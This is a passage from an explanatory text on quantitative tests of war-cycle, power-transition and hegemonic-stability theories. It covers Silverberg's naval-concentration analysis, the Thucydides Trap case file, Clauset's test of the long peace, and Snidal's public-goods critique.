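The Second World War was the hardest case for Goldstein because it came at the beginning of an upswing instead of the end. He suggested that the First World War had left the question of leadership open, and that American and Soviet industry made a second great war affordable unusually soon. He admitted that this explanation was ad hoc. He added that one exception in ten would not matter much, but because this was the most recent case, nobody could know whether it was a single deviation or the start of a new pattern.

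### Silverberg's test of the naval data

Beck and Goldstein argued about battle deaths, but Silverberg tested the data on which long-cycle theory rests, which are yearly figures for naval strength from 1494 onwards. Modelski and Thompson had collected these figures and gave him an updated version.

He first had to deal with problems in Modelski and Thompson's indices. One of these gives the leading power's share of naval strength in each year. To calculate it, they decided which state led between one global war and the next, then used that state's share even in years when another navy was larger. England, for example, trailed the Dutch or the French for long stretches of the seventeenth century. The index therefore assumes their dates for each state's leadership, which makes it unsuitable for testing whether leadership follows a cycle. This does not undermine their finding that only four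 states ever held half of the world's naval strength.

Their other index measures how concentrated naval power is, regardless of who holds it. Silverberg found that the shares used to calculate it did not always add up to one, and in some years were off by as much as 10 per cent. The number of powers in the formula was inconsistent, and he could not reproduce some of the values.

He replaced both with the Herfindahl index, which can be calculated without deciding which state was the leader. Economists use it to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. Here it is the sum of the squares of each navy's share. The index would be 1 if one state owned every warship and 0.25 if there were four equal navies. If three navies held 50, 30 and 20 per cent, it would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38.

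The spectrum of this index has no peak at 110 years, the cycle length he attributed to Modelski and Thompson, or at any other length. Instead, it follows a power law, which appears on logarithmic scales as a straight line with a slope of –1.83. Doubling the length of a swing therefore makes it about three and a half times as strong. Century-long swings in naval power are large, but no larger than one would expect from the size of the 50-year and 200-year swings.

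For comparison, throws of a die would give a slope of 0, and a random walk would give a slope of –2. Naval concentration behaves much like a random walk. Silverberg confirmed this with a measure of memory, on which 0 means that an event's effect soon fades and 1 means that it never does. Naval concentration scored 0.89.

Silverberg also looked for Goldstein's fifty-year cycle in battle deaths. Many years have no deaths and a few have enormous numbers, so he first fitted a model that allowed for this, for a long-run trend and for the change in 1815. Deaths were far more clustered than random events would be. Once he accounted for the clustering, no cycle length stood out, including fifty years. He measured the memory in war deaths at 0.34, much lower than for the random walk that Conybeare had described. Silverberg and Conybeare thus disagree about how persistent war is, but neither found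 a cycle.

Silverberg also used the index to date hegemonic eras. He treated every year above a threshold as hegemonic, named the state with the largest high-seas fleet as the hegemon, and repeated this with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5. The index is mostly between 0.25 and 0.35, so a small change to a threshold in that range alters the eras and the interruptions between them. Within that range, the eras look "more fractal than cleanly cyclical", with gaps of many different lengths. He thought a threshold between 0.25 and 0.3 came closest to the usual accounts of naval historians.

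The political scientist Diana Richards argued in 1993 that naval leadership follows a chaotic process rather than a cycle or chance. Such a process obeys fixed rules but is hard to predict. Silverberg found signs of chaos in his own index, though not in the leading-power series that Richards had used. He considered the evidence weak because there were only 507 yearly values.

The short record also limits Silverberg's main result. The record's 507 years cover fewer than five cycles of 110 years. Spectral analysis of such a record can compare waves that fit into it four times (127 years) or five times (101 years), but it can barely distinguish lengths in between. If leadership followed an irregular cycle that sometimes took 85 years and sometimes 122, the spectrum might show only a low hump that is easy to miss. The result therefore rules out a clear and regular cycle but not an irregular one.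 It also shows that a persistent random process could account for the rises and declines in the data, so anyone who proposes a cycle as well needs separate evidence for it.

### Why short records suggest long cycles

Silverberg's power law also helps explain why earlier researchers kept finding cycles. If longer swings are always stronger, the strongest swing in a record will be the longest one that fits in it. A swing that takes up the whole record looks like a trend, and one must fit twice to appear to repeat, so researchers tend to find a cycle about half as long as their record, whatever the record's length.

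Economists in the twentieth century typically had 100 to 150 years of statistics and found long waves of 50 to 60 years, so their data covered only about two or three waves. Studies of war fit this pattern less neatly. *The War/Hegemony Debate 1* listed several that used Quincy Wright's data. J. E. Moyal found a 200-year cycle in 450 years of wars, which is also about two repetitions. Frank Denton and Warren Phillips used 420 years of data and found cycles of about 25 years and of 80 to 120 years. A related study of political values in American party platforms found a 152-year cycle in only 120 years of documents, less than one full repetition. David Singer and Thomas Cusack looked at the period since 1816 and found hardly any sign of regular timing.

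However, the artefact does not explain Modelski's 105-year cycle, because half of five centuries is 250 years. Modelski also got his figure by choosing wars, not from a spectrum, so the gap calculation is the more relevant criticism of his work.

Silverberg also objected to a later article by Modelski and Tessaleno Devezas, which arranged world history into nested processes of different lengths and reported that the number of repetitions falls with length according to a power law with an exponent of –0.9991. In a record of 8,000 years, a process that takes 800 years fits ten times and one that takes 80 years fits a hundred times, so by division the exponent has to be –1 whether or not the processes exist.

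### Waves instead of cycles

Some defenders responded by changing the wording. Tausch (2007), in *War Cycles*, wrote that, given the criticism by Beck and Silverberg, "waves" or "tendencies" were more appropriate terms than cycles. He still argued that battle deaths follow a W-shaped pattern between great wars, falling after one war, rising to a lesser peak, then falling again before rising to the next great war. To show this, he fitted separate curves to the periods 1495–1648, 1649–1816 and 1817–1945, which accounted for 92, 34 and 50 per cent of the variation respectively.

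These fits are weak evidence. The curves were sixth-order polynomials, which can change direction up to five times, while a W needs only three turns. A curve this flexible will follow the main ups and downs of almost any series. Tausch also ended each period with one of the deadliest wars on record, so the last stroke of the W was guaranteed to point upwards.

The forecasts were no more modest under the new wording. Tausch cited a prediction by Christopher Chase-Dunn and Bruce Podobnik that gave a 50 per cent chance of a global war by about 2020, with the United States facing either Japan or a German-led Europe. No such war took place, but a 50 per cent forecast is compatible with either outcome, and judging the method would take many such forecasts.

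Thompson also took a looser position. In *Revising a Long-term Perspective on Kondratieff Phenomena*, he described economic waves with a "rough periodicity" of 40 to 60 years and wrote that there was no reason to think their timing would stay the same. The waves in his own table last from 40 to 75 years. Such variable timing is more plausible than a strict calendar, but it makes the theory much less useful for forecasting, because the next wave could last nearly twice as long as the previous one.

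Aguiar-Conraria and his co-authors offered a better answer, wavelet analysis, which is designed for irregular cycles. Ordinary spectral analysis compares the whole series with waves that never change. To show why this can mislead, they created an artificial series with a four-year cycle in its first half and a six-year cycle in its second. The spectrum showed both cycles but not when each occurred. Wavelet analysis slides short waves that fade out at both ends along the series. It maps which cycle lengths were strong at which dates, and it correctly dated both cycles in the artificial series.

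When Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues applied the method to Goldstein's war data, they found a cycle of about 60 years, but only from the early 1700s to the mid-1800s. They found no cycle before the mid-1600s, and a cycle of about 30 years in the twentieth century. They concluded that Beck was wrong to reject cycles altogether. They also concluded that Goldstein was wrong about the link between inflation and war, since the data gave little support to the idea that war cycles come before inflation cycles.

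This is the best statistical evidence for a war cycle, but it is weak. A 60-year cycle repeats only two or three times in a century and a half, and the finding reaches only the 10 per cent level of significance. A wavelet map covers many combinations of date and cycle length, so some patches will reach that level even in random data. The later 30-year cycle probably reflects the two world wars, like the 26-year cycle that Goldstein dismissed. The test also concerned the severity of war and a cycle of around 60 years, so it does not directly support a century-long cycle of world leadership.

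### Tests since 2015

More recent studies have mostly examined whether wars follow a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate and the chance of a new one does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. If wars needed time to build up, as cycle theorists believe, very short gaps between them should be rarer than in a Poisson process.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts (2015)* examined armed conflicts from 1500 to 2015. The gaps between those with more than 25,000 casualties matched a Poisson process, and the number of these conflicts in separate periods of equal length was consistent with a constant rate. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars (2019)* found that the gaps between wars that began from 1823 to 2003 also matched a Poisson process. The sizes of these wars looked like independent draws from a single distribution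 in which most wars are small and a few are enormous.

The result about sizes matters more for Goldstein's theory. He claimed only that wars are deadlier at certain points in his cycle, not that they break out more often, and independent sizes would contradict that claim. However, the data cover only 180 years, so the test could easily miss a slow cycle.

These studies provide little evidence about Modelski's theory because they include many wars that he considered irrelevant to leadership. The five that he considered relevant could be evenly spaced even if the hundreds of others were not.

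*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval (2023)* gave more mixed results. It divided the record of conflicts between states into eras and found random timing plausible in only two of them. This does not necessarily support cycle theories, because the main alternative it tested was a power law, in which conflicts come in bursts with occasional very long pauses. Such timing is less regular than chance, whereas a cycle has to be more regular.

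Other recent work claiming that history is highly regular illustrates the small-N problem. *Regularities in the dynamics and development of the International System (2014)* identified four successive "systemic wars": the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. It excluded the Second World War on theoretical grounds and fitted a curve to the lengths of the other three. The fit was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but three random points fit a curve of this type equally well about one time in eight. *Decoding the International System (2015)* reported fits of 0.98 and 0.99 for straight lines through four successive cycles. With four points and several quantities to choose from, such close fits are not very surprising.

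### What a few cases can show

Goldstein called the underlying difficulty an "N = 1 problem". The past five centuries are not a sample from a larger set of world histories, so he considered standard significance tests inappropriate and aimed for the most coherent description of the one history available. This is a reasonable response to the lack of data, but it makes it hard to say what would count as a failure.

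Testing the steps inside a cycle is more promising than testing the cycle as a whole. There have been only a few global wars, but each lasted many years and left many records. Goldstein himself did this in his later paper, setting long waves aside to examine how war, industrial production, prices, innovation and wages affected one another. For every year from 1779 to 1935, he predicted each of the five variables from the previous fifteen years of data on all five.

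The individual links are easier to test than the cycle, because every year provides an observation. In his 1988 book, Goldstein found that since 1790 war helped to predict later prices in Britain, France and Germany, but prices did not help to predict war. The effect was weaker between 1648 and 1815, and he found nothing significant before 1648. Conybeare used a different version of the test on the whole period and judged the evidence weak, perhaps because he did not separate the later years from the earlier ones.

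Models of this kind also need a lot of data. Goldstein had to estimate 75 coefficients in each of his five equations from 157 years of data, and he left out the Second World War because his theory treated it as unusual. When Aguiar-Conraria and his co-authors estimated a smaller model with only war and inflation, it contained thirteen cycles, ranging in length from 4 to 330 years. Such a model can show whether one variable helps predict another, but its cycles mean very little.

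Historians can also trace the steps in each proposed mechanism without statistics. Toynbee and Modelski proposed nearly the same dates for their wars, so timing cannot show which of them is right, but their mechanisms should have left different evidence. If Toynbee was right that the memory of war keeps the peace, speeches, letters and votes should show that politicians and voters who had never lived through a great war were readier to risk one. If Modelski was right, governments that challenged the leading state should have been responding to its shrinking fleet and weakening hold on trade. If Rasler and Thompson are right that a burst of innovation pays for a navy, state budgets should show that revenue from the new industries rose before the fleet grew in each case.

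A small number of cases is most useful for refuting strong claims. Modelski held that all four of his conditions for leadership were necessary, so a single leading power that lacked one of them would refute this claim. That would require no statistics, only agreement on the facts of the case. Finding the expected steps in all five cases would make his mechanism more credible, but it would not show how often the same steps occurred without leading to a global war. Learning that would also require examining periods when a leader's naval share fell and no such war followed.

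## Whether the balance of power predicts major wars

In both long-cycle theory and power transition theory, war becomes more likely as a dominant state loses its lead. The danger comes from the leader's shrinking share of the world's naval power in long-cycle theory, and from one particular state overtaking another in power transition theory. Researchers can test both claims even if wars do not recur at regular intervals.

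### What each theory rules out

According to long-cycle theory, a global war is unlikely while one navy is far ahead and becomes likely only after its share of naval power has declined for a long time. A global war that broke out near the peak of the leader's share would contradict the theory.

Rasler and Thompson added a second condition, arguing that concentrated power brings peace only when it lies in fleets and the economies behind them, and that concentration on land makes war more likely. When Spain, France or Germany gathered a large share of western Europe's military strength, it threatened the trade and security of the leading sea power. In their theory, the most dangerous time is therefore when the leading navy is in decline and one continental army is outgrowing the rest.

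The theory is also less strict than it sounds. Modelski and Thompson expected a lot of conflict in two of the four phases, global war and the later delegitimization phase. By Rasler and Thompson's dates, the Seven Years' War, the Crimean War and the Franco-Prussian War all fall in delegitimization phases. If about half of all years fall in phases when the theory predicts conflict, many wars will fit it by chance.

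Gilpin's theory predicts fewer wars between great powers while a hegemon is strong. Power transition theory predicts that pairs of states in which one overtakes the other will fight more often than pairs whose ranking stays the same. Balance-of-power theory predicts that evenly matched pairs will fight least.

### Naval power and global war

Rasler and Thompson tested their theory with yearly data on Britain and the United States in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Like Goldstein, they asked whether past values of one series improved forecasts of another. Rapid growth in new industries was followed by a lead in those industries, and then by a longer-lasting naval lead. Innovation and leadership helped predict warfare, and warfare in turn affected innovation and the concentration of power.

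These results support the economic half of the theory. But the tests covered only warfare and war preparations by Britain and the United States, and Rasler and Thompson acknowledged in a note that they had not tested global war as such. Five global wars in five centuries are hardly enough for a statistical test, so the part of the theory about global war depends on comparing the five cases.

Only four of the five global wars are usable, because the naval figures start in 1494, when the first one began, and don't cover the years before it. The First World War fits well. Houweling and Siccama (1992) observed in *Escalation to world war* that on its eve naval strength was more evenly spread than in any year since 1815 except 1865. The eighteenth century fits less well, because no state held more than half of the world's naval strength from 1723 to 1809, yet the next global war on Modelski's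 list did not start until 1792. Low concentration may make a global war possible, but it is little help in predicting when one will start.

Houweling and Siccama, two Dutch political scientists, also pointed out that nobody had measured the peace that leaders are supposed to bring. If a leading state keeps order, other states should fight one another less while it is strong. Modelski had documented the treaties and declarations of the leading powers, but he had not compared them with those of other great powers. France and Sweden, for example, guaranteed the settlement of 1648, although neither was ever the leading naval power.

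They also noted an awkward case that is not in Thompson's 1984 list. By their account, Spain briefly held more than half of the large warships during its war with the Dutch and English, but lost that position before the war ended. A naval majority evidently did not guarantee leadership.

### How the dates of hegemony change the result

Britain between 1815 and 1939 is the usual test case for Gilpin's claim, because the data are good and the period covers both the height of British power and its decline. K. Spiezio tested Gilpin's theory on this case in 1990. Cupitt, Whitlock and Whitlock (1993) compared several theories on it in *British Hegemony and Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1815-1939*. They counted militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting, and related them to measures of British economic and military capacity.

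When Britain was stronger, the great powers had fewer disputes, at least on some measures. Cupitt and colleagues found less support for the phases into which the theories divide the period. They found none for the phases implied by Gilpin's theory or by world-system theory, and some for Modelski's phases, but that result was very sensitive to a single data point. The link between British strength and fewer disputes rests on one country's rise and decline, which is a single episode however many yearly observations it contains. Anything else that changed between 1815 and 1939 could account for the pattern.

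Mansfield found that many of the central tests of the relationship between hegemony and war gave much the same results whichever list of wars he used, even though the leading lists correlate poorly. The results changed when he used different dates for hegemony.

By Gilpin's dates for hegemony, there were consistently more wars between or involving great powers when there was no hegemon, but by Wallerstein's and Levy's dates there were consistently more when there was one. A test using Modelski's dates, limited to wars between states, found more war when there was no leader.

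The dates themselves explain much of this disagreement:

- *Gilpin.* Mansfield took his hegemonic periods as 1815–1914 and 1945–80. All the years before 1815, when the great powers fought constantly, count as years without a hegemon.
- *Wallerstein.* His Dutch hegemony began in 1625 and so includes most of the Thirty Years' War. His British hegemony ended in 1873, so four decades with hardly any fighting between great powers count as years without a hegemon.
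- *Levy.* His hegemons are the states that threatened to dominate Europe, and one of his periods is 1797–1815, when Napoleon was trying to do exactly that.
- *Modelski.* The years without a leader are 1580–1609, 1688–1713, 1802–15 and 1937–45. All of them fall within his own global wars, so it is no surprise that they were violent.

These tests therefore reveal less about the effect of hegemony than about how each scholar defined it. Mansfield described his findings as preliminary. He also cited earlier work by the political scientist J. David Singer and two colleagues, who found that preponderance seemed to inhibit great-power war between 1820 and 1965 but that the fit was unimpressive. They recommended analysing the nineteenth and twentieth centuries separately.

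Researchers can avoid disputed dates by measuring the concentration of power directly for every year. One such test, covering 1816 to 2007, combined concentration with a scale of cooperation devised by the political scientist Konstantinos Travlos. A year gains one point if nearly all the great powers belong to an active peace organisation or take part in regular congresses, and another if nearly all of them share an alliance aimed at none of them. It loses one and a half points if some great powers are allied against others. The early 1820s have the highest score and the 1950s and 1960s the lowest.

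The international system was most peaceful when power was concentrated and the great powers also cooperated. If that is right, a hegemon's strength is not enough by itself to keep the peace. But cooperation is both a cause and a sign of peace. Governments form hostile alliances when they already expect trouble, so a low measure of cooperation may reflect a coming war instead of explaining it.

### Overtaking

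Power transition theory is easier to test because every pair of great powers provides an observation. Organski and Jacek Kugler reported in *The War Ledger* that overtaking led to war among the strongest contenders but not among great powers in general. Houweling and Siccama thought Organski and Kugler's procedure had serious flaws and repeated the test with different data in *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988). They found a link between overtaking and war in both groups, statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

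Their later article gives the figures. They divided 1816–1975 into eight periods, mostly of about twenty years, and listed every pair of great powers in each. They then sorted the 119 pairs by relative power, counting a pair as unequal if the two states' scores differed by 20 per cent or more.

| Pair of great powers | Pairs | Went to war | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overtook the other | 26 | 12 | 46% |
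| Roughly equal, no overtaking | 18 | 4 | 22% |
| Unequal, no overtaking | 75 | 17 | 23% |

Pairs of states in which one overtook the other in power went to war about twice as often as other pairs. Equal power alone made no difference, which counts against both balance-of-power theory and the simpler idea that parity is dangerous in itself. Among the three or four strongest states, 8 of the 17 pairs with an overtaking fought, compared with 3 of the 19 without one.

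This is the strongest result for any of the theories in this section, but it rests on fewer events than the table suggests. Many pairs of states fight at once in a world war, so the pairs are not independent. All the fighting that Houweling and Siccama recorded among the strongest states comes from five wars: the Crimean War, the Franco-Prussian War, the two world wars and the Korean War.

Their rule for newcomers also creates some of the overtakings. When a state joined the list of great powers with a higher score than an existing member, they counted it as having overtaken that member. The United States joined in 1900 and China in 1950. China therefore counted as overtaking weaker great powers in the same year it entered the Korean War, even if its relative power had not changed.

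The order of events is uncertain too. Within a twenty-year window, a war can come before the overtaking and even cause it, as when victory in 1871 enlarged Germany and weakened France. Houweling and Siccama acknowledged that no theory specifies how soon a war should follow and called their own design "rather primitive".

They also tested Charles Doran's idea that states go to war at turning points in their own rise or decline. Among the strongest powers, 11 of the 20 cases with a turning point involved war, compared with none of the 16 without one. Turning points therefore look like an even better predictor of war than overtaking. But a peak can only be recognised once the decline has begun, so the theory is more useful for explaining past wars than for predicting future ones.

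Overtaking can hardly explain why some wars between two states spread and others do not. Houweling and Siccama suggested that dispersed power explains why some spread. In 1875 Britain and Russia warned Germany against attacking France again, and there was no war. In July 1914 Britain waited, with a smaller share of world power than at any time since 1816. This combination of the two theories is plausible, although it rests on the two world wars. Britain also hesitated because it feared that a promise to fight would embolden France and Russia and that a refusal would embolden Germany, a dilemma that a stronger Britain would also have faced.

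Organski's followers had mostly limited the theory to the industrial era, when economies began to grow at very different speeds. The political scientist Woosang Kim extended it to 1648–1815 by counting the support of allies as well as each state's own strength. He found that great powers were more likely to fight when the two sides were roughly equal. His result differs from Houweling and Siccama's finding that equality alone made no difference, perhaps because they compared states without counting their allies.

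In *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, Moul suggested that equality might be dangerous because nobody can measure power precisely. When two sides are close in power, each can believe it is stronger and expect to win.

Very little quantitative research covers the period before 1816. In *Islands in a Sea of Fog*, Travlos (2016) reviewed 3,430 articles in three leading journals and found only 41 with quantitative evidence from before that date. Thompson had written or co-written about a third of the articles in Travlos's slightly larger sample. Travlos did not find that earlier wars followed different patterns, which supports the use of older data. But much of the long-run evidence comes from Thompson, who helped develop the theory, and few others have checked it.

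### The Thucydides Trap

The political scientist Graham Allison brought a version of power transition theory to a wide audience with *Destined for War*, his 2017 book on China and the United States. He named the danger after Thucydides, whose account of Athens and Sparta had also inspired Gilpin. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's team at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and twelve of them ended in war.

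Twelve of the 16 rivalries in the case file ended in war, but the file includes no comparable rivalries without a rising power. If three quarters of those had also ended in war, the rise of a challenger would explain nothing. Houweling and Siccama's table does include such rivalries, and it shows that overtaking doubled the rate of war within a period of some twenty years, from about 23 to 46 per cent. That is a serious increase in risk but well short of "three times out of four".

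The longer the period a case covers, the more likely it is to include a war. The case of the Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire covers two centuries, and its listed outcome is the wars of 1526–66, 1593–1606 and 1683–99. Almost any two neighbouring great powers would have fought at some point in so long a period, whether or not one of them was rising.

Other cases fit the trap loosely. Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War partly to stop the Habsburgs from building a fleet in the Baltic, but the war had begun twelve years earlier as a religious and constitutional conflict inside the Holy Roman Empire. England fought the Dutch between 1652 and 1674, but according to the file, Dutch dominance survived those wars. The file also describes Spain as threatening to displace Portugal in the 1490s, but Modelski dated the start of Portugal's world leadership to that same decade.

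Allison's team defended itself against the charge that it had handpicked its cases. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* states that the usual problem of selection bias does not arise because the project looked for every case since 1500, not a sample. The researchers took their cases from standard histories and used *The New Cambridge Modern History* to settle disagreements.

This answer works only if we can tell which cases belong in the full set. The Belfer Center acknowledged that there is no agreed measure of national power, and it was still looking for further cases. Historians also write more about rivalries that led to war than about those that faded away, so a search through standard histories will probably miss peaceful ones. Five additional peaceful cases would lower the rate of war from 75 to 57 per cent.

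Graduate students and faculty at New York University repeated the exercise and found 21 cases. They then excluded three that were driven by dynastic or religious quarrels, including the rivalry between France and the Habsburgs, which is one of Allison's twelve wars. Their exclusions are also debatable, but the two teams counted different numbers of cases when asking nearly the same question.

Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides’ Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, raised similar objections about selection and measurement, and also warned against the analogy with Athens and Sparta. *Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* points out that a rate for a class of events is not the probability of a single event. Using the rate as that probability requires showing that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. Most of the sixteen cases involved monarchies, disputed borders or rival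 colonies, and only two, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, came after the invention of nuclear weapons. Both were among the four that stayed peaceful.

Allison did not claim statistical proof. Hanania noted in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics* that an appendix to the book lists the small number of cases among seven objections that Allison called straw men. Allison's reply in effect accepted that the cases would not satisfy a statistician. He wanted to show how rivalries become dangerous and how four of them avoided war. The individual histories can show this without the proportion that ended in war. In 1494, for instance, Spain and Portugal agreed to divide the new territories because they had recently fought a costly war, were short of money, and feared excommunication. But Allison also inferred from the count that war between China and the United States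 was likelier than most people thought, an inference that needs the statistical support the count cannot give.

The trap also applies to few wars. Only six of the 95 wars between states since 1816 meet the project's own criteria.

### Peace between great powers since 1945

Many people take the absence of great-power war since 1945 as evidence that something fundamental has changed. Whether this peace began in 1945 or 1953 depends on how one classifies China. In Houweling and Siccama's data, China was a great power from 1950, so the Korean War, in which it fought the United States and Britain, was a great-power war.

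In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked how surprising the post-war record is, using the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the longest gap was 18 years. The smallest war killed about 1,000 people in battle, and the largest, the Second World War, killed more than 16 million.

The test simulates many histories in which wars start at a constant average rate and their sizes are drawn from a fixed distribution. If long quiet spells are common in these histories, a quiet spell in the real record is not proof that the risk has fallen.

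Both the violence of 1914–45 and the relative calm afterwards fall within the range produced by a model in which the risk of war stays constant. Clauset calculated that the post-war pattern would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend.

This result is not evidence that the risk has stayed the same. Suppose large wars had broken out once a decade on average and the rate halved in 1945. We would expect about three large wars by 2003, against about six at the old rate. But even at the old rate, three or fewer would occur by luck about one time in six, so a researcher who saw three could not rule out luck, although the risk had halved. Clauset wrote that the record limits how large any change can have been, and that the long peace may be more fragile than its proponents believe.

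He went further in a remark that the University of Colorado Boulder (2018) reprinted, inferring that the international system evidently limits how far individuals or coalitions can alter its long-run behaviour. The test does not establish that, because two centuries of effort may have changed the risk by an amount too small to detect, or in different directions at different times.

Clauset's test also covers large wars of every kind, including those between smaller states. For wars between great powers, how unusual the peace since 1950 appears depends on which wars are counted. Levy counted 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with a great power on each side, or about one every seven and a half years. If that rate had continued, the chance of no new one in the 76 years since 1950 would be about 1 in 25,000. Among the three or four strongest states, however, only five wars broke out between 1816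 and 1950, or about one every 27 years. At that rate, the chance of 76 years without a new one is about 6 per cent, which is unusual but not extraordinary.

The difference arises because great-power wars had already become much rarer by the nineteenth century. Levy found a downward trend across his whole period. Nuclear weapons and American dominance cannot account for all of the decline, since much of it came before either existed.

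Scholars disagree about what has kept the peace since then:

- *Nuclear weapons.* Three of the six cases in which a top-ranking state went through an overtaking without fighting another top-ranking state are the United States, the Soviet Union and China in 1966–75, all of them nuclear powers by then. The Korean War fits as well, because China did not yet have the bomb. Organski, by contrast, held that nuclear weapons do not deter war.
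- *Trade.* Countries that depend on each other's markets have more to lose from fighting. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined an earlier statistical study of armed disputes, replaced disputes with full-scale wars as the outcome, and found no significant effect of trade or alliances. Wars are so rare that such a test could easily miss a real effect.
- *American power.* *The Continuation of History* argues that power transition theory is consistent with both the long peace and the peaceful end of the Cold War. In total output the Soviet Union never caught up with the United States, so the theory would not have predicted a war between them.

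The disagreement over how to measure American power affects whether the evidence supports power transition theory. On the index that Houweling and Siccama used, some top powers overtook others in the late 1960s and early 1970s, so the absence of war is a failure for the theory unless nuclear weapons explain it. If power is measured by total output, the United States remained dominant over the Soviet Union throughout, and the absence of war is consistent with the theory.

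These explanations cannot be tested separately on the record since 1945 because no long period had one of their causes without the others. The United States emerged from the war with the largest economy and the first atomic bombs, and it began lowering trade barriers within a few years. The American share of rich countries' output fell between 1953 and 1975 without a great-power war, which is weak evidence against the idea that peace depends on the size of the American lead. But nuclear arsenals and trade both grew in those years and could have made up for the decline.

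A future in which American dominance ended while nuclear deterrence and trade continued would be more informative. Rasler and Thompson considered several such futures in the late 1990s. They thought the Second World War had probably ended Europe's capacity to start global wars, and they hoped nuclear weapons had made such wars too irrational to fight. They were not confident, because earlier challengers had repeatedly made the irrational choice to fight on several fronts at once, and because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had come close to war. They worried most about East Asia, where China might integrate into the existing order, break up, or seek dominance as Spain, France and Germany had done in Europe.

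## Whether cooperation needs a single leader

Hegemonic stability theory can fail because its predictions do not fit the history of trade and finance, or because its conclusion does not follow from its premises. Most early critics started with its logic, which can be checked without historical data.

### From free riding to one provider

Kindleberger expected states to free-ride, leaving others to pay for a stable world economy, unless one of them was big enough to supply it alone. No world government can tax them, so each considers only its own costs and benefits. A state will therefore supply stability only if its own gain exceeds the full cost.

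In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson had worked out this logic for groups of all kinds. He called a group "privileged" if at least one member values a public good enough to pay for it alone. He and Richard Zeckhauser used the idea to explain why the largest members of an alliance tend to pay more than their share.

Suppose one large state and three small ones would all benefit from a fund for emergency loans. The fund costs 10 and is worth 12 to the large state and 3 to each small one. The small states will not set it up, since even together they would gain only 9. The large state pays the whole 10 for a net gain of 2, and each small state gains 3 without paying.

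Suppose the large state then declines, and the fund is worth only 8 to it. The fund costs 10, so the state would lose 2 by paying alone, and it stops. If no other arrangement is possible, the fund disappears, even though it would still be worth 17 to the four states together.

### Snidal's small group

The political scientist Duncan Snidal, in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (1985), pointed out that this conclusion assumes that the good really is public and that states cannot act collectively. He thought the second assumption was probably false. If states can agree to share a cost, the fund survives the large state's decline. Together, the large state and one small state gain 11 from it. If they pay 7.5 and 2.5, each is 0.5 better off than without it.

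The table shows what happens as the large state continues to decline.

| Value of the fund to the large state | Smallest group that gains by paying | Joint gain of that group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The large state alone | 2 |
| 8 | The large state and one small state | 1 |
| 6 | The large state and two small states | 2 |
| 3 | All four states | 2 |

In the last row all four states are equal, as in the world of small countries where Kindleberger expected too little stability. They can still make a deal, but only if all four join. A hegemon's decline increases the number of states that must agree, which makes agreement harder but not impossible. Snidal concluded that cooperation under a hegemon is only a special case of international cooperation.

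He also argued that a hegemon's decline could leave the group as a whole better off and spread the benefits more fairly. In the example, the large state at its height paid the entire cost and received 57 per cent of the benefit. If all four states later pay in proportion to what they gain, the large state pays about 4.7 and each small state about 1.8. The large state's net gain is then 3.3, which is more than it gained as a hegemon. The two-state deal is less fair, because one small state pays 2.5 while the other two still pay nothing.

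Negotiation among several states can produce a larger total gain than a hegemon acting alone, because a hegemon buys only as much of the good as suits itself. Suppose that doubling the fund would cost another 10 and bring the four states another 14 in benefits, of which the hegemon would receive 8. The hegemon will not pay for the extension, and the group's net gain stays at 11. Suppose the small states later grow and the large one shrinks, so that the group's total benefits are unchanged but no state will pay for the fund alone. If the four negotiate and agree to the double fund, their net gain rises to 15.

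However, they could have negotiated over the extension while the hegemon was still strong. Decline could improve matters only if something had prevented this. Perhaps they had no habit of bargaining because the basic fund had been supplied free. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, also called Snidal's defence of his conclusion "ill-founded" but offered another model that supported the same criticism of hegemonic stability theory.

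### When the deal fails

States may fail to reach a bargain even when the arithmetic makes one possible. If the large state has three possible partners, each small state would prefer one of the others to pay, because a partner gains 0.5 while a bystander gains 3. If all three wait, the fund is not set up and they gain nothing. The free-rider problem thus returns among the states that might replace the hegemon, and it gets worse as their number grows. The political scientist David Lake thought it might become insurmountable with as few as five or six leading states.

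The partners also need a way to enforce the deal. If the large state pays first and the small one then withholds its 2.5, the large state must either pay the full 10 for something worth 8 or abandon the project. Paying in instalments reduces this risk, and it falls further when the states deal with each other repeatedly and can monitor each other.

The states also have to agree on how to split the cost. In the two-state deal, the small state could pay anything from 2 to 3 without either state losing. If all four take part, the large state's share could be anywhere from 1 to 8, so the joint gain is larger but there is also a much wider range to negotiate over. Each state has a reason to understate what the fund is worth to it. If the large state claims a benefit of 7.2 and the small one 2.1, the total falls short of the cost, and a deal that would have helped both falls through. Negotiation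 also takes time and money, and the pair has a joint gain of only 1 to cover it.

Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, used such difficulties to partly defend hegemonic theory. She argued that the critics "overstate their case" because the assumptions they attacked stand for real obstacles, namely that each state's best choice depends on what the others do and that governments know too little about one another. She also credited Snidal with a good discussion of how small groups quarrel over shares.

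Snidal's argument therefore refutes the strong claim that an open and stable economy requires a hegemon. It is much weaker against the claim that a hegemon helps, because a state that gains enough to pay for everything itself does not have to find partners, check their honesty or agree on their shares.

Agreement is harder still between military rivals, because an acceptable deal has to benefit each of them without changing the balance of power. Gowa noted that governments would need to know how much the others value each outcome and agree on a common scale for measuring gains, which she considered unlikely.

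### Whether free trade is a public good

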